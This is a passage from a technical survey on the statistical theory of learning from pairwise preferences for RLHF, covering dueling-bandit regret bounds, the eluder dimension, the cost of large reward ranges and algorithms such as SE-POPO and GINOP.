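Suppose the reference policy produces each of two responses half the time, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The better response loses a comparison with probability 0.27. If it loses the first comparison and rewards must lie in $[0,1]$, maximum likelihood estimates its reward as 1 below the other's. At $\beta = 0.01$, the next policy then produces the better response with probability about $e^{-100}$. If both responses in each pair come from this policy, practically every pair contains two copies of the worse response, and labels on those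 pairs cannot correct the mistake. If the second response comes from the reference policy, half of all pairs compare the two responses, and the learner soon recovers.

Kim and colleagues' theorem excludes this case in two ways. It requires batches large enough to overcome the initial coverage, so no policy depends on a single unlucky label. Its bound also contains $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the optimal policy's features in any direction. If one feature distinguishes the two responses, $\lambda$ is about 0.1 at $\beta = 0.5$ but about $e^{-100}$ at $\beta = 0.01$, because the optimal policy then almost never gives the worse response. The theorem therefore guarantees fast convergence when $\beta$ is moderate and the batches are large, while the warning applies when $\beta$ is small.

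The lower bound for online DPO is also consistent with the theorem. In the rare-response example, the initial coverage coefficient is about $e^{1/(8\beta)}$, so the first batch alone must contain at least that many labels. Online DPO needs a similar number, collected one per round.

Language-model training is closer to the theorem's setting than to the warning's, since it uses a few large batches and the current model still writes varied responses. In a test of DEPO on AlpacaEval prompts, pairs from the current policy led to a win rate of 92.5% after three rounds, compared with 91.7% for pairs that combined a response from the previous round's policy with one from the original reference model. Average reward was also much higher, at 0.21 against −2.63. Zhang, Tang and colleagues suggest that comparisons with the original model are often too easy to be informative. But the pairs that included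 a reference response also took their other response from an older policy, so the test does not isolate the effect of the reference response.

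## Regret bounds for interactive reward learning

When a chatbot shows each user two responses and asks which is better, bad responses do harm while they produce data. Cumulative regret measures that harm. Much of the theory of this trade-off comes from dueling bandits, a model in which the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins.

### Regret for a pair of options

Let $x_t^*$ be the best option in round $t$, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two that the learner picks. There are two standard measures of regret for the round:

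$$\text{average: } r^*(x_t^*) - \frac{r^*(x_t)+r^*(y_t)}{2}, \qquad \text{weak: } r^*(x_t^*) - \max\big(r^*(x_t), r^*(y_t)\big).$$

If the best option has reward 1 and the learner picks options with rewards 0.8 and 0.2, the average regret is 0.5 and the weak regret is 0.2. Weak regret suits a user who takes the better response and ignores the other. Both measures use plain reward, so the logarithmic bounds for $J_\beta$ do not apply to them.

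Average regret reaches zero only when both options are optimal, which usually means comparing the best option with itself. Such a comparison is a coin flip whatever the rewards are, so its label contains no information about them. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) defines a pair's uncertainty as the most that two plausible reward functions can differ on the reward gap between its options. This is zero for identical options, so an exploration bonus based on it favours distinct ones.

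Weak regret lets the learner compare its best guess with any other option without incurring extra regret. Even so, Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, prove a worst-case lower bound for weak regret of the same order as the earlier one for average regret.

### A linear algorithm step by step

Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, propose an algorithm called Maximum-Informative-Pair. Each round offers $K$ options. We write $x$ for an option's feature vector and $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$ for its reward, with both vectors of length at most 1. After some initial rounds with random pairs, the algorithm does the following in round $t$:

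1. Fit $\hat\theta_t$ to all labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Add up $z_s z_s^\top$ over all past pairs, where $z_s = x_s - y_s$, to get the matrix $V_t$.
3. Keep option $x$ as promising if $\langle\hat\theta_t, x-y\rangle + \eta\|x-y\|_{V_t^{-1}} > 0$ for every other option $y$.
4. Among all pairs of promising options, pick the one with the largest width $w_t = \|x_t-y_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$.
5. Observe the winner and add the comparison to the data.

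The width of a pair, $\|z\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$, shrinks as comparisons accumulate in the direction $z$. The constant $\eta$ comes from a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round after the initial ones,

$$\|\hat\theta_t-\theta^*\|_{V_t} \le \eta = \frac{\kappa}{2}\sqrt{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{2T}{d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta}.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and wide in the others. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the estimated reward difference between two options is off by at most $\eta$ times their width.

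The best option therefore stays promising, because its true advantage over every other option is never negative. A promising option $x$ can trail the best by at most $\eta\|x_t^*-x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ in the estimate, and the estimate can be off by at most the same amount. Since step 4 picks the widest pair, both chosen options are within $2\eta w_t$ of the best. A round can have high regret only if its comparison is informative, which is how the algorithm learns while keeping regret low.

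The last step is to bound the sum of the widths. Suppose first that every pair has a feature difference of length 1 along one of $d$ perpendicular directions. After $s$ comparisons in one direction, the width there is $1/\sqrt s$. Over $T/d$ comparisons, these widths add up to about $2\sqrt{T/d}$, so the total for all $d$ directions is about $2\sqrt{dT}$.

The elliptical potential argument extends this to arbitrary pairs. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by $1+w_t^2$. But the feature differences have length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of $V_t$ add up to at most $4T$, and the determinant cannot exceed $(4T/d)^d$. After the initial rounds it is at least 1, so

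$$\sum_t \log(1+w_t^2) \le d\log\frac{4T}{d}.$$

The squared widths therefore sum to order $d\log T$, so the widths sum to order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$ by Cauchy-Schwarz. Multiplying by $2\eta$, which is of order $\kappa\sqrt d$, gives total regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

Bengs and colleagues obtain the same dependence on $d$ and $T$ by choosing the pair differently. Their algorithm, CoLSTIM, adds random noise to each option's estimated reward, in proportion to the estimate's uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest resulting value first. The second option is the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its advantage over the first. This second choice keeps the algorithm exploring even if the noise is tiny and the first choice is nearly greedy.

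The two papers report conflicting simulation results for Maximum-Informative-Pair, both with $d = 10$ and $K = 50$. Saha and Gopalan found that it beat every existing method they tried, while Bengs and colleagues found it only slightly better than picking pairs at random and much worse than CoLSTIM. Bengs and colleagues had to choose the settings for Maximum-Informative-Pair themselves because the original experiments did not report them. If $\eta$ is too large, nearly every option stays promising, and step 4 picks the most uncertain pair of all.

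### Lower bounds

Saha and Gopalan derive a lower bound on regret by using a preference algorithm to solve a problem with numerical scores. Whenever the algorithm selects two options to compare, the learner plays both, observes a noisy score for each and reports which was higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two noise terms is logistic, so the reported winner follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A preference algorithm with low regret over $T$ comparisons would have low regret over $2T$ plays of the score problem, so known lower bounds for the score problem also limit how low the preference algorithm's regret can be.

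The resulting lower bound is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, a factor of $\sqrt d$ below the upper bound for Maximum-Informative-Pair. A second algorithm by Saha and Gopalan closes this gap when the number of options $K$ is small. It divides the comparisons into stages so that the choice of pairs within a stage does not depend on that stage's labels. This allows tighter confidence intervals and gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, ignoring the dependence on $\kappa$ and further logarithmic factors.

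With $d = 10$ and $K = 50$, $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ is about $6.3\sqrt T$, while $d\sqrt T$ is $10\sqrt T$. The two rates agree when the number of options $K$ is exponential in $d$, because $\log K$ is then of order $d$. For very large sets of options, such as all vectors of length at most 1, linear bandits have a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$, which carries over to preferences by the same kind of reduction. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, so $d\sqrt T$ is the more relevant rate.

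### Comparing trajectories

In sequential problems, the learner picks two policies per round, runs each for $H$ steps and sees which trajectory the labeller prefers. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) assumes that a trajectory's reward is linear in $d$ known features of the whole trajectory. The reward need not be a sum over steps, so the best action can depend on everything that happened earlier.

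Their algorithm has the same structure as Maximum-Informative-Pair, with each policy's expected features in place of an option's features. Each label is a comparison of two random trajectories, but regret depends on the policies' averages, so the proof shows that the matrix $V_t$ computed from expected features stays within a constant factor of the one computed from observed trajectories, plus a term of order $d$ up to logarithms.

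If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the regret is again of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, for fixed bounds on features and weights. The number of states does not matter. This case includes text generation, where the next state is just the current text plus the new token. With unknown transitions, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound becomes

$$\kappa d\sqrt T + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT},$$

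up to logarithms. For $S = 100$, $A = 10$, $H = 10$ and $d = 20$, the coefficients of $\sqrt T$ are $20\kappa$, about 14,000 and about 45,000. Unless $\kappa$ exceeds about 2,900, most of this bound comes from learning how the environment behaves, not from learning what the labeller wants.

### General preference functions and the eluder dimension

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2022) allows any class of functions that give the probability of one trajectory beating another. Its algorithm assumes that some policy beats or ties every other, but not that a reward function exists. It keeps all functions whose squared distance from the least-squares fit, summed over past pairs, is at most some $b$. A pair's width is the largest disagreement about that pair between two functions in this set. As before, the learner compares the most uncertain pair of policies among those that could still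 be optimal.

Without a linear structure there is no matrix $V_t$ and no determinant to bound. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, takes its place. A query $x$ is $\alpha$-independent of earlier queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if there are two functions in the class with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f_1(x_i)-f_2(x_i)\big)^2} \le \alpha \quad\text{but}\quad f_1(x)-f_2(x) > \alpha.$$

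The eluder dimension at scale $\alpha$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is $\alpha'$-independent of the ones before it, for some fixed $\alpha'\ge\alpha$. (Chen and colleagues write "at least" in the second condition, which matters only for ties.)

Two functions of the form $f(z) = \theta z$, where $z$ is a single number and $\theta$ is between −1 and 1, can differ by as much as 2 at a first query of $z = 1$. If they agree to within $\alpha$ there, they also agree to within $\alpha$ everywhere between −1 and 1, so no later query in this range is a surprise. In $d$ dimensions, unit queries along the $d$ axes give $d$ surprises.

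Starting with small queries can produce more surprises. With $\alpha = 0.015$, the sequence 0.01, 0.1, 1 has three surprises in one dimension. Two functions whose $\theta$ differs by 1 are 0.01 apart on the first query but 0.1 apart on the second. If $\theta$ differs by 0.1, the functions are about 0.01 apart on the first two queries combined and 0.1 apart on the third. Each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ allows roughly one more surprise per dimension. For features of length at most $L$ and weights of length at most $B$, the eluder dimension is of order $d\log(LB/\alpha)$.

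For a class with eluder dimension $d_E$, pairs of width above $w$ can occur only about $b\,d_E/w^2$ times. The $t$-th largest width is therefore at most about $\sqrt{b\,d_E/t}$, and the $T$ widths sum to order $\sqrt{b\,d_E T}$. Since $b$ is of order $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of distinguishable functions in the class, regret from learning preferences is of order $\sqrt{d_E T\log N}$. For linear preference functions, $d_E$ and $\log N$ are both about $d$, so the regret is again of order $d\sqrt T$. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for the linear case that matches except for a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the term for unknown transitions.

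This regret measures lost probability of winning instead of lost reward. The two measures agree up to constants when reward differences are small, but a response with reward 5 below the best loses to it in 99.3% of comparisons and one with reward 10 below loses in 99.995%, so their regrets are almost equal.

The logistic function also makes the eluder bound much larger. Chen and colleagues' bound for $\sigma(\langle\theta,z\rangle)$ has an extra factor equal to the square of the ratio between the logistic function's largest and smallest slopes. That factor is about 6 if rewards differ by up to 2 and about 1,400 if they differ by up to 5. Recent work by Ben Yahmed and colleagues avoids this factor in the leading term of the regret.

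Chen and colleagues also consider $n$ trajectories per round, with a label for every pair. For about the same total number of trajectories, the preference part of the regret falls by a factor of $\sqrt n$. But each round requires $n(n-1)/2$ labels, or 45 for ten trajectories. For a fixed number of labels, the bound on the average gap keeps the same order, so the method reduces only the number of trajectories needed.

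### Turning comparisons into rewards

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) reduces learning from preferences to learning from rewards. The learner compares each trajectory $\tau$ with a fixed trajectory $\tau_0$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that $\tau$ wins equal $r^*(\tau)-r^*(\tau_0)$. With enough labels, the learner can estimate this difference and pass it to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were the reward. Subtracting the constant $r^*(\tau_0)$ does not change which policy is best. If prompts vary, each prompt needs its own fixed response.

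Using the win rate itself as the reward would be simpler but can favour the wrong policy. Let $\tau_0$ have reward 0. A policy that always earns 1 wins 73.1% of comparisons against $\tau_0$, while one that earns 3 or 0 with equal probability wins 72.6%, even though its expected reward is higher, at 1.5.

A standard algorithm can use the simulated rewards if its guarantee still holds when they contain small errors. It must also work with one reward for the whole trajectory, because the comparisons do not show how much each step contributed.

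The number of labels needed depends on how the learner estimates the log odds. Estimating them to within a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels if the two trajectories are equally good and about 15,000 if their rewards differ by 5. Comparing against a weak $\tau_0$ therefore takes more labels as the policy improves. If the algorithm runs 10,000 trajectories and estimates the log odds separately for each, it needs 4 million labels even if every trajectory is only as good as $\tau_0$.

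Sharing information across trajectories through a reward model reduces the number of labels needed. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the estimates so far and requests labels on a new trajectory only if two of these functions differ on it by more than $\varepsilon_0$. If each estimate has an error of order $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{d_E}$, this happens at most $d_E$ times, by the definition of the eluder dimension $d_E$. Each estimate then takes order $\kappa d_E/\varepsilon_0^2$ labels, for a total of order $\kappa d_E^2/\varepsilon_0^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This total does not depend on how many trajectories the algorithm runs.

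Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that the reduction has a guarantee for the final policy but not for regret. If $\tau_0$ is worse than the best trajectory, using it adds the same amount of regret in every round. Wu and Sun instead compare each new policy with the previous one, so both policies being compared improve over time. Total regret is about twice that of a single sequence of policies because each policy appears in two consecutive rounds.

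Repeated labels on one pair also help less when labellers have systematic biases. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, compare each trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy and collect labels from $M$ sources. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\omega$ over $T$ rounds. The regret is of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With $M = 4$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the first term is 50, while a bias of one percentage point in every round makes $\omega$ equal to 100.

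### How much harder preferences are

The Gumbel argument shows that comparisons are at least as hard to learn from as scores with the same noise. Fisher information, which limits how precise an estimate can be, measures how much harder they are. It is $1/3$ for a noisy score difference and $\sigma'(\Delta)$ for the label which that difference determines, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward. A label therefore carries 75% as much information as a score difference when the options are equally good, 31% when $\Delta = 2$ and 2% when $\Delta = 5$.

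Regret thus grows at the same rate in $d$ and $T$ with preferences as with scores, and the extra regret from using preferences comes from lopsided comparisons. A regret-minimizing learner makes fewer of these as it improves, because both options it compares get closer to the best one. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude from their bound that preferences are statistically as efficient as direct rewards, although the bound still has a lower-order term proportional to $\kappa$.

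### When only the final model matters

When only paid labellers see the intermediate responses, minimizing regret can waste labels. Suppose one unknown reward weight equals 0.5. Two good responses differ by 0.1 in the corresponding feature, while two bad ones, whose rewards average 5 below the best, differ by 1. Estimating the weight to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40,000 comparisons of the good pair but only about 430 of the bad pair. If each comparison's regret is the average over its two responses, the total is about 1,000 for the good pair and 2,100 for the bad pair. Minimizing regret therefore means choosing the good pair, which needs 94 times as many labels.

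Average regret also penalizes useful comparators. XPO always includes a response from the reference policy. In the example with responses A, B and C, that response has an expected reward of 0.41, while the best response has a reward of 2. Even if XPO's other response were always the best one, average regret would grow by about 0.8 per round.

A regret bound also doesn't necessarily mean that an online method needs fewer labels than an offline one to produce a good final model. By the usual conversion, regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ gives a model within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in plain reward after order $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The offline bound of Zhu and colleagues is of order $\kappa^2\Lambda(\pi^*)^2d/\varepsilon^2$. The online bound is smaller only when $\Lambda(\pi^*)^2$ exceeds $d$, meaning that the offline data cover the best policy poorly.

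## The cost of a large reward range

Both bounds contain the square of the curvature constant, $\kappa^2$, which is about 91 when rewards differ by at most 2 and about 485 million when they can differ by 10. Large reward gaps are not unusual. If a question has one correct answer, labellers almost always prefer it to a wrong one, and the Bradley-Terry model can represent a preference this consistent only as a large difference in reward.

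### What one label reveals about a gap

A label's Fisher information about a reward gap $z$ is $\sigma'(z)$, the slope of the logistic function. This is because the information equals the squared rate at which the win probability changes with the gap, divided by the label's variance, and both the rate and the variance equal $\sigma'(z)$. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(z)}$.

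| Gap $z$ | Better response wins | Slope $\sigma'(z)$ | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

When the reward gap between two responses is large, nearly all the information about its size comes from upsets, the comparisons in which the worse response wins. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 upsets, and at a gap of 10, about one comparison in 22,000 is an upset. Even at a gap of 5, a batch of 100 labels contains no upsets about half the time, and the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is then infinite.

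When one response wins nearly every comparison, the labels are excellent evidence that it is better but poor evidence of how much better. This matters when a learner has to rank two good responses by comparing each with a weak one. For example, if responses W, P and Q have rewards 0, 8 and 10, P beats W in 99.97% of comparisons and Q beats W in 99.995%. Estimating the reward difference between P and Q from their comparisons with W, with a standard error of 0.1, takes about 5 million labels if they are split evenly between the two pairs. Comparing P with Q directly takes about 950 labels for the same standard error.

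### How the slope enters the proofs

The curvature constant is the inverse of the smallest slope that any pair of responses could have:

$$\kappa = \max_{|z|\le R_{\max}}\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{R_{\max}} + e^{-R_{\max}}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ enters the standard proofs when they convert errors in win probabilities into errors in reward, by dividing by the slope of the curve that maps reward differences to win probabilities. Since these proofs do not control how lopsided the compared pairs are, they use the smallest slope for every pair, even nearly balanced ones. The bound on the final error grows with $\kappa$, so the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy grows with $\kappa^2$.

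The constant $\kappa$ can also affect what an algorithm does. DEPO's exploration bonus has a theoretical width proportional to $\kappa$. In practice, Zhang, Tang and colleagues replace this width with a fixed number divided by the median uncertainty of stored pairs, which keeps the typical bonus about the same size in every round.

XPO's error bound contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, so the number of labels it needs contains $e^{4R_{\max}}$. Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and noted that every earlier guarantee had it, offline or online. Several later papers have shown that much of this dependence comes from the choice of comparison response.

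### When the comparison policy never changes

Some algorithms do need a number of samples exponential in $R_{\max}$. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies an optimistic learner that always compares its new response with one from the reference policy, as XPO and SELM do in theory. For $R_{\max} = 10$, the paper's counterexample has the same rewards as W, P and Q. The reference policy produces P and Q with probability $1/M$ each and W otherwise. For $\beta \le 1$ and $M$ between 4 and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, with probability at least 1/64, the learner's gap in $J_\beta$ stays at least 0.01 for up to $\min(M, e^{R_{\max}}/2)$ rounds. With $R_{\max} = 10$ and $M = 10{,}000$, that is 10,000 rounds.

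Over that many rounds, P and Q may both win every comparison with W, and the reference policy may never sample one as the opponent for the other. The labels then give the learner no reason to prefer Q over P. The constants 1/64 and 0.01 are small, but the delay is exponential in the reward range when $M$ is large enough.

Drawing both responses from the current policy does not always solve the problem. Li and Yan show that VPO, which samples this way, can keep a gap of at least 1/2 in $J_\beta$ for $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, or about 11,000 at $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. In their example, one of three equally likely responses is better than the other two, and the calibration policy usually gives that response. If it is missing from the first pair, which happens with probability 4/9, optimism raises the other two relative to it. Under the next policies, almost every comparison is between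 those two and gives no information about how either compares with the best response. This suggests that the exponential factor in VPO's guarantee does not come only from a loose proof.

Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures its optimism relative to the current policy. For $A$ responses with unrelated rewards and no KL penalty, its regret is of order $(A^{3/2}R_{\max}^{3/2} + A^2R_{\max})\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. No term is exponential in $R_{\max}$, so the Bradley-Terry model does not by itself force an exponential dependence when the set of responses is finite. However, the bound is of little use for text because it grows with the number of possible responses.

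### SE-POPO: a better opponent in stages

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, had already proposed a method for larger problems. Its inner algorithm, POPO, compares each new response with one from a fixed comparison policy $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ and tries to keep preference regret low:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^*\succ y') - P(y_t\succ y')\big], \qquad y^*\sim\pi^*,\; y_t\sim\pi^{(t)},\; y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}.$$

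This regret is a difference in win probabilities, so the proof does not have to invert the logistic function. POPO's exploration bonus is also based on win probabilities. It favours reward functions under which the new policy would often beat $\pi_{\text{sam}}$, whereas XPO's bonus favours those under which a high value is achievable. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so raising the estimated reward of a response that already wins nearly every comparison adds almost nothing to POPO's bonus.

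Computing this bonus exactly requires new samples from the policy during optimization, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Reweighting samples from $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ instead gave very poor results. They therefore kept only the part that depends on the comparison response, which is the average of $\sigma\big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\big)$ over responses $y'$ from $\pi_{\text{sam}}$. Like XPO's bonus, this term lowers the probability of comparison responses, but its effect weakens as that probability moves away from its value under the reference policy.

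Low preference regret does not guarantee a high reward. Against W, P's win rate is only 0.0003 below Q's, although its reward is 2 lower. A lemma shows that this cannot happen when the opponent is good enough. If $r^*(y) - r^*(y')\le 1$, then

$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(y) \le 20R_{\max}\big[P(y^*\succ y') - P(y\succ y')\big].$$

The full algorithm, SE-POPO, finds such an opponent in stages:

1. Start with $\pi_{\text{sam}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.
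2. Run POPO for $T$ rounds against $\pi_{\text{sam}}$.
3. Use POPO's output as the new $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ and repeat, for a total of $\lceil R_{\max}\rceil$ runs.

When $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ is weak, the best policy beats it almost every time, so a policy with low preference regret must beat it well over half the time. Each early stage only has to raise the reward by about 1, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and does not need to measure large gaps precisely. After about $R_{\max}$ stages, $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ is close enough to the best policy for the lemma to apply.

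For very small $\beta$, SE-POPO needs on the order of $dR_{\max}^7\log|\mathcal R|/\varepsilon^2$ labels, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ in plain reward. The table compares how fast the label bounds grow with the reward range, omitting all other factors.

| $R_{\max}$ | Earlier linear algorithms, $\kappa^2$ | SE-POPO, $R_{\max}^7$ | XPO, $e^{4R_{\max}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
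| 2 | 91 | 128 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 78,000 | 485 million |
| 10 | 485 million | 10 million | $2\times10^{17}$ |

For reward ranges above 2, SE-POPO's factor is smaller than $\kappa^2$ only when the range exceeds about 6.6. Its theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the pair, whereas linear rewards produce logistic win probabilities. Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing $d$ with a general measure of complexity, but such a measure may itself grow with $\kappa$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a lower bound under which the ordinary eluder dimension grows with $\kappa$ for logistic models.

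### What the SE-POPO experiments tested

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B SFT for three rounds on chat prompts, using a reward model to label preferences. On held-out prompts, the win rate against the starting model was 72.4% for iterative DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. SE-POPO's lead over XPO was larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, at about two points, but the judge there was GPT-4o rather than the reward model. None of these experiments varied the reward range, so they do not test whether SE-POPO's advantage grows with it.

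In a separate, more relevant comparison of samplers, Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with either both responses from the current policy or one of them from the original model. After three rounds, sampling both from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% on AlpacaEval prompts and an average reward of −0.02, while sampling one from the original model gave 89.4% and −2.63. Their table swaps the two rewards, but the assignment given here matches their main results and discussion. Training against the original model produced a policy that usually beat it but improved less in reward, as the theory predicts when the opponent is too weak.

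### GINOP: choosing both responses together

SE-POPO changes its opponent from one stage to the next, while GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses a new pair in every round. Let $\hat r$ be the maximum likelihood reward, and let $w(y,y')$ be the largest disagreement about the gap between $y$ and $y'$ among reward functions that fit the data. GINOP labels the pair that maximizes

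$$\hat r(y) + \hat r(y') + w(y,y').$$

Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 5, 4.8 and 0. If $w$ is 0.5 for the first two, that pair scores 10.3. If $w$ is 3 for the first and third, that pair scores 8. Comparing the first response with itself scores 10, because $w$ is zero. GINOP therefore picks the two good responses, and would pick the weak one only if its uncertainty made up for its low reward.

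The chosen pair scores at least as high as a pair that combines either of its responses with the best one, so the round's average regret is at most $w$. The true gap between the two responses is at most the sum of their shortfalls from the best response, which is twice the average regret. A very lopsided comparison can therefore occur only in a round with high regret, so as the learner improves, the slope is close to its maximum of $1/4$ in most rounds.

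To make use of this, Ben Yahmed and colleagues define a locally sensitive eluder dimension. The ordinary version compares any two functions in the class, while the new one compares each reward function with the true one. Let $g(z)$ be its predicted reward gap for a pair $z$ and $g^*(z)$ the true gap. The pair counts as a surprise at scale $\epsilon$ if some reward function has total excess log loss of at most $\epsilon^2$ on earlier pairs but

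$$\sigma'\big(g^*(z)\big)\big(g(z)-g^*(z)\big)^2 > \epsilon^2.$$

The slope reduces the weight of errors on lopsided pairs, just as it reduces the information in their labels. For linear rewards, the resulting dimension is of order $d\log(1+1/\epsilon)$, without a factor of $\kappa$.

Let $d_\sigma$ be this dimension and $N$ the number of distinguishable reward functions. GINOP's regret in plain reward is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

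$$\sqrt{T\,d_\sigma\log N} + \kappa\,d_\sigma^2\log N,$$

which becomes $d\sqrt T + \kappa d^3$ for linear rewards. The first term matches the known lower bound for linear rewards, and the second does not grow with $T$ except through logarithms.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtain a similar result with a different rule in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. Their algorithm first picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then an opponent that also has a high estimated reward and about which plausible reward functions disagree. They stress that the learner has to control the regret of both responses even if only the first one matters, because a weak opponent makes the comparison lopsided even when the first is optimal.

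The proof by Zhang, Li and colleagues separates rounds with small estimation errors from the rest. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that an earlier analysis of this kind could leave regret proportional to $T$ before the estimates become accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid this by bounding the number of rounds with inaccurate estimates. For linear rewards, this adds a term of order $d^2R_{\max}^2\kappa^2$, which is larger than GINOP's $\kappa d^3$ unless $d$ is large relative to $R_{\max}^2\kappa$.

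### When the constant still dominates

The term $\kappa d^3$ is lower-order only when $T$ is very large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it exceeds $d\sqrt T$ until $T$ reaches $\kappa^2d^4$. With $d = 10$ and $R_{\max} = 5$, this threshold is about 226 million rounds.

To bring the average regret down to $\varepsilon$, GINOP needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2 + \kappa d^3/\varepsilon$ labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with the same $d$ and $R_{\max}$, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 1.5 million. The second term is larger for any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.0007, so at realistic accuracies the term containing $\kappa$ makes up nearly the whole bound. The total is still much smaller than the older bound of $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 226 million here.

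GINOP's bound becomes smaller than the older regret bound $\kappa d\sqrt T$ after roughly $d^4$ rounds, or 10,000 for $d=10$. In simulations with 30 options and $d=10$, GINOP already had lower regret than Maximum-Informative-Pair and CoLSTIM over 2,000 rounds. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute this to the older algorithms' use of $\kappa$ in their exploration rules. In a second simulation, with a nonlinear reward, the one existing method that avoids $\kappa$ had regret similar to GINOP's, which supports that explanation.

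Nobody has shown that the remaining $\kappa$ term is necessary. Li and Yan's bound has no such term for a finite set of unrelated responses, and SE-POPO avoids it under a different assumption about preferences.

### What a fixed dataset cannot do

An adaptive learner can change which response it compares others against as it discovers better ones. In the example with W, P and Q, a few labels show that P and Q both beat W. The learner can then compare P with Q, and a majority vote of nine labels correctly picks Q 99.8% of the time.

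If a fixed dataset contains only pairs from the reference policy, and that policy produces P and Q once in 10,000 responses each, only one pair in 50 million compares P with Q. Nearly all the other pairs containing P or Q compare it with W, and those labels give almost no information about whether P or Q is better. Poor coverage makes comparisons involving good responses rare, and the large reward gap makes most of those comparisons uninformative.

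A fixed dataset avoids the second problem if it contains many pairs of good responses with similar rewards. Its builders would need such responses before training, from another model or from a reference policy that already produces them. If the reference policy often gives several good answers to a prompt, changing the opponent helps little.

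## Choosing comparisons by experimental design

A team usually has far more candidate pairs than it can label. Ten thousand prompts with ten responses each give 450,000 pairs, and a budget of 10,000 labels covers about 2% of them. Many teams choose the pairs to label at random. Optimal design, the statistical theory of how to choose measurements, applies directly when the reward is linear in known features.

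### What a comparison adds to the estimate

Let $z$ be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses to the same prompt, so that their true reward gap is $\langle\theta^*,z\rangle$. A label on this pair carries information $\sigma'(\langle\theta^*,z\rangle)$ about the gap. Adding up what $n$ labels reveal about $\theta^*$ gives the information matrix

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'\big(\langle\theta^*,z_i\rangle\big)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

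For large $n$, the estimated gap of any pair $z$ has a variance of about $z^\top H^{-1}z$, whether or not anyone has labelled that pair.

A label adds more to $H$ if the feature difference is long or the comparison is close, and these two criteria can conflict. Suppose two pairs have feature differences in the same direction, with lengths 1 and 0.2. If the longer pair has a reward gap of 1, its label is about 20 times as informative as the shorter pair's. If the gap is 10, the shorter pair's label is about 90 times as informative. The best choice therefore depends on $\theta^*$, which the learner does not know.

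Static designs avoid this problem by ignoring the slopes. If all gaps are small, every slope is close to $1/4$ and $H$ is about a quarter of $\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$. This sum depends only on the features, so a team can optimize it before collecting labels.

### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

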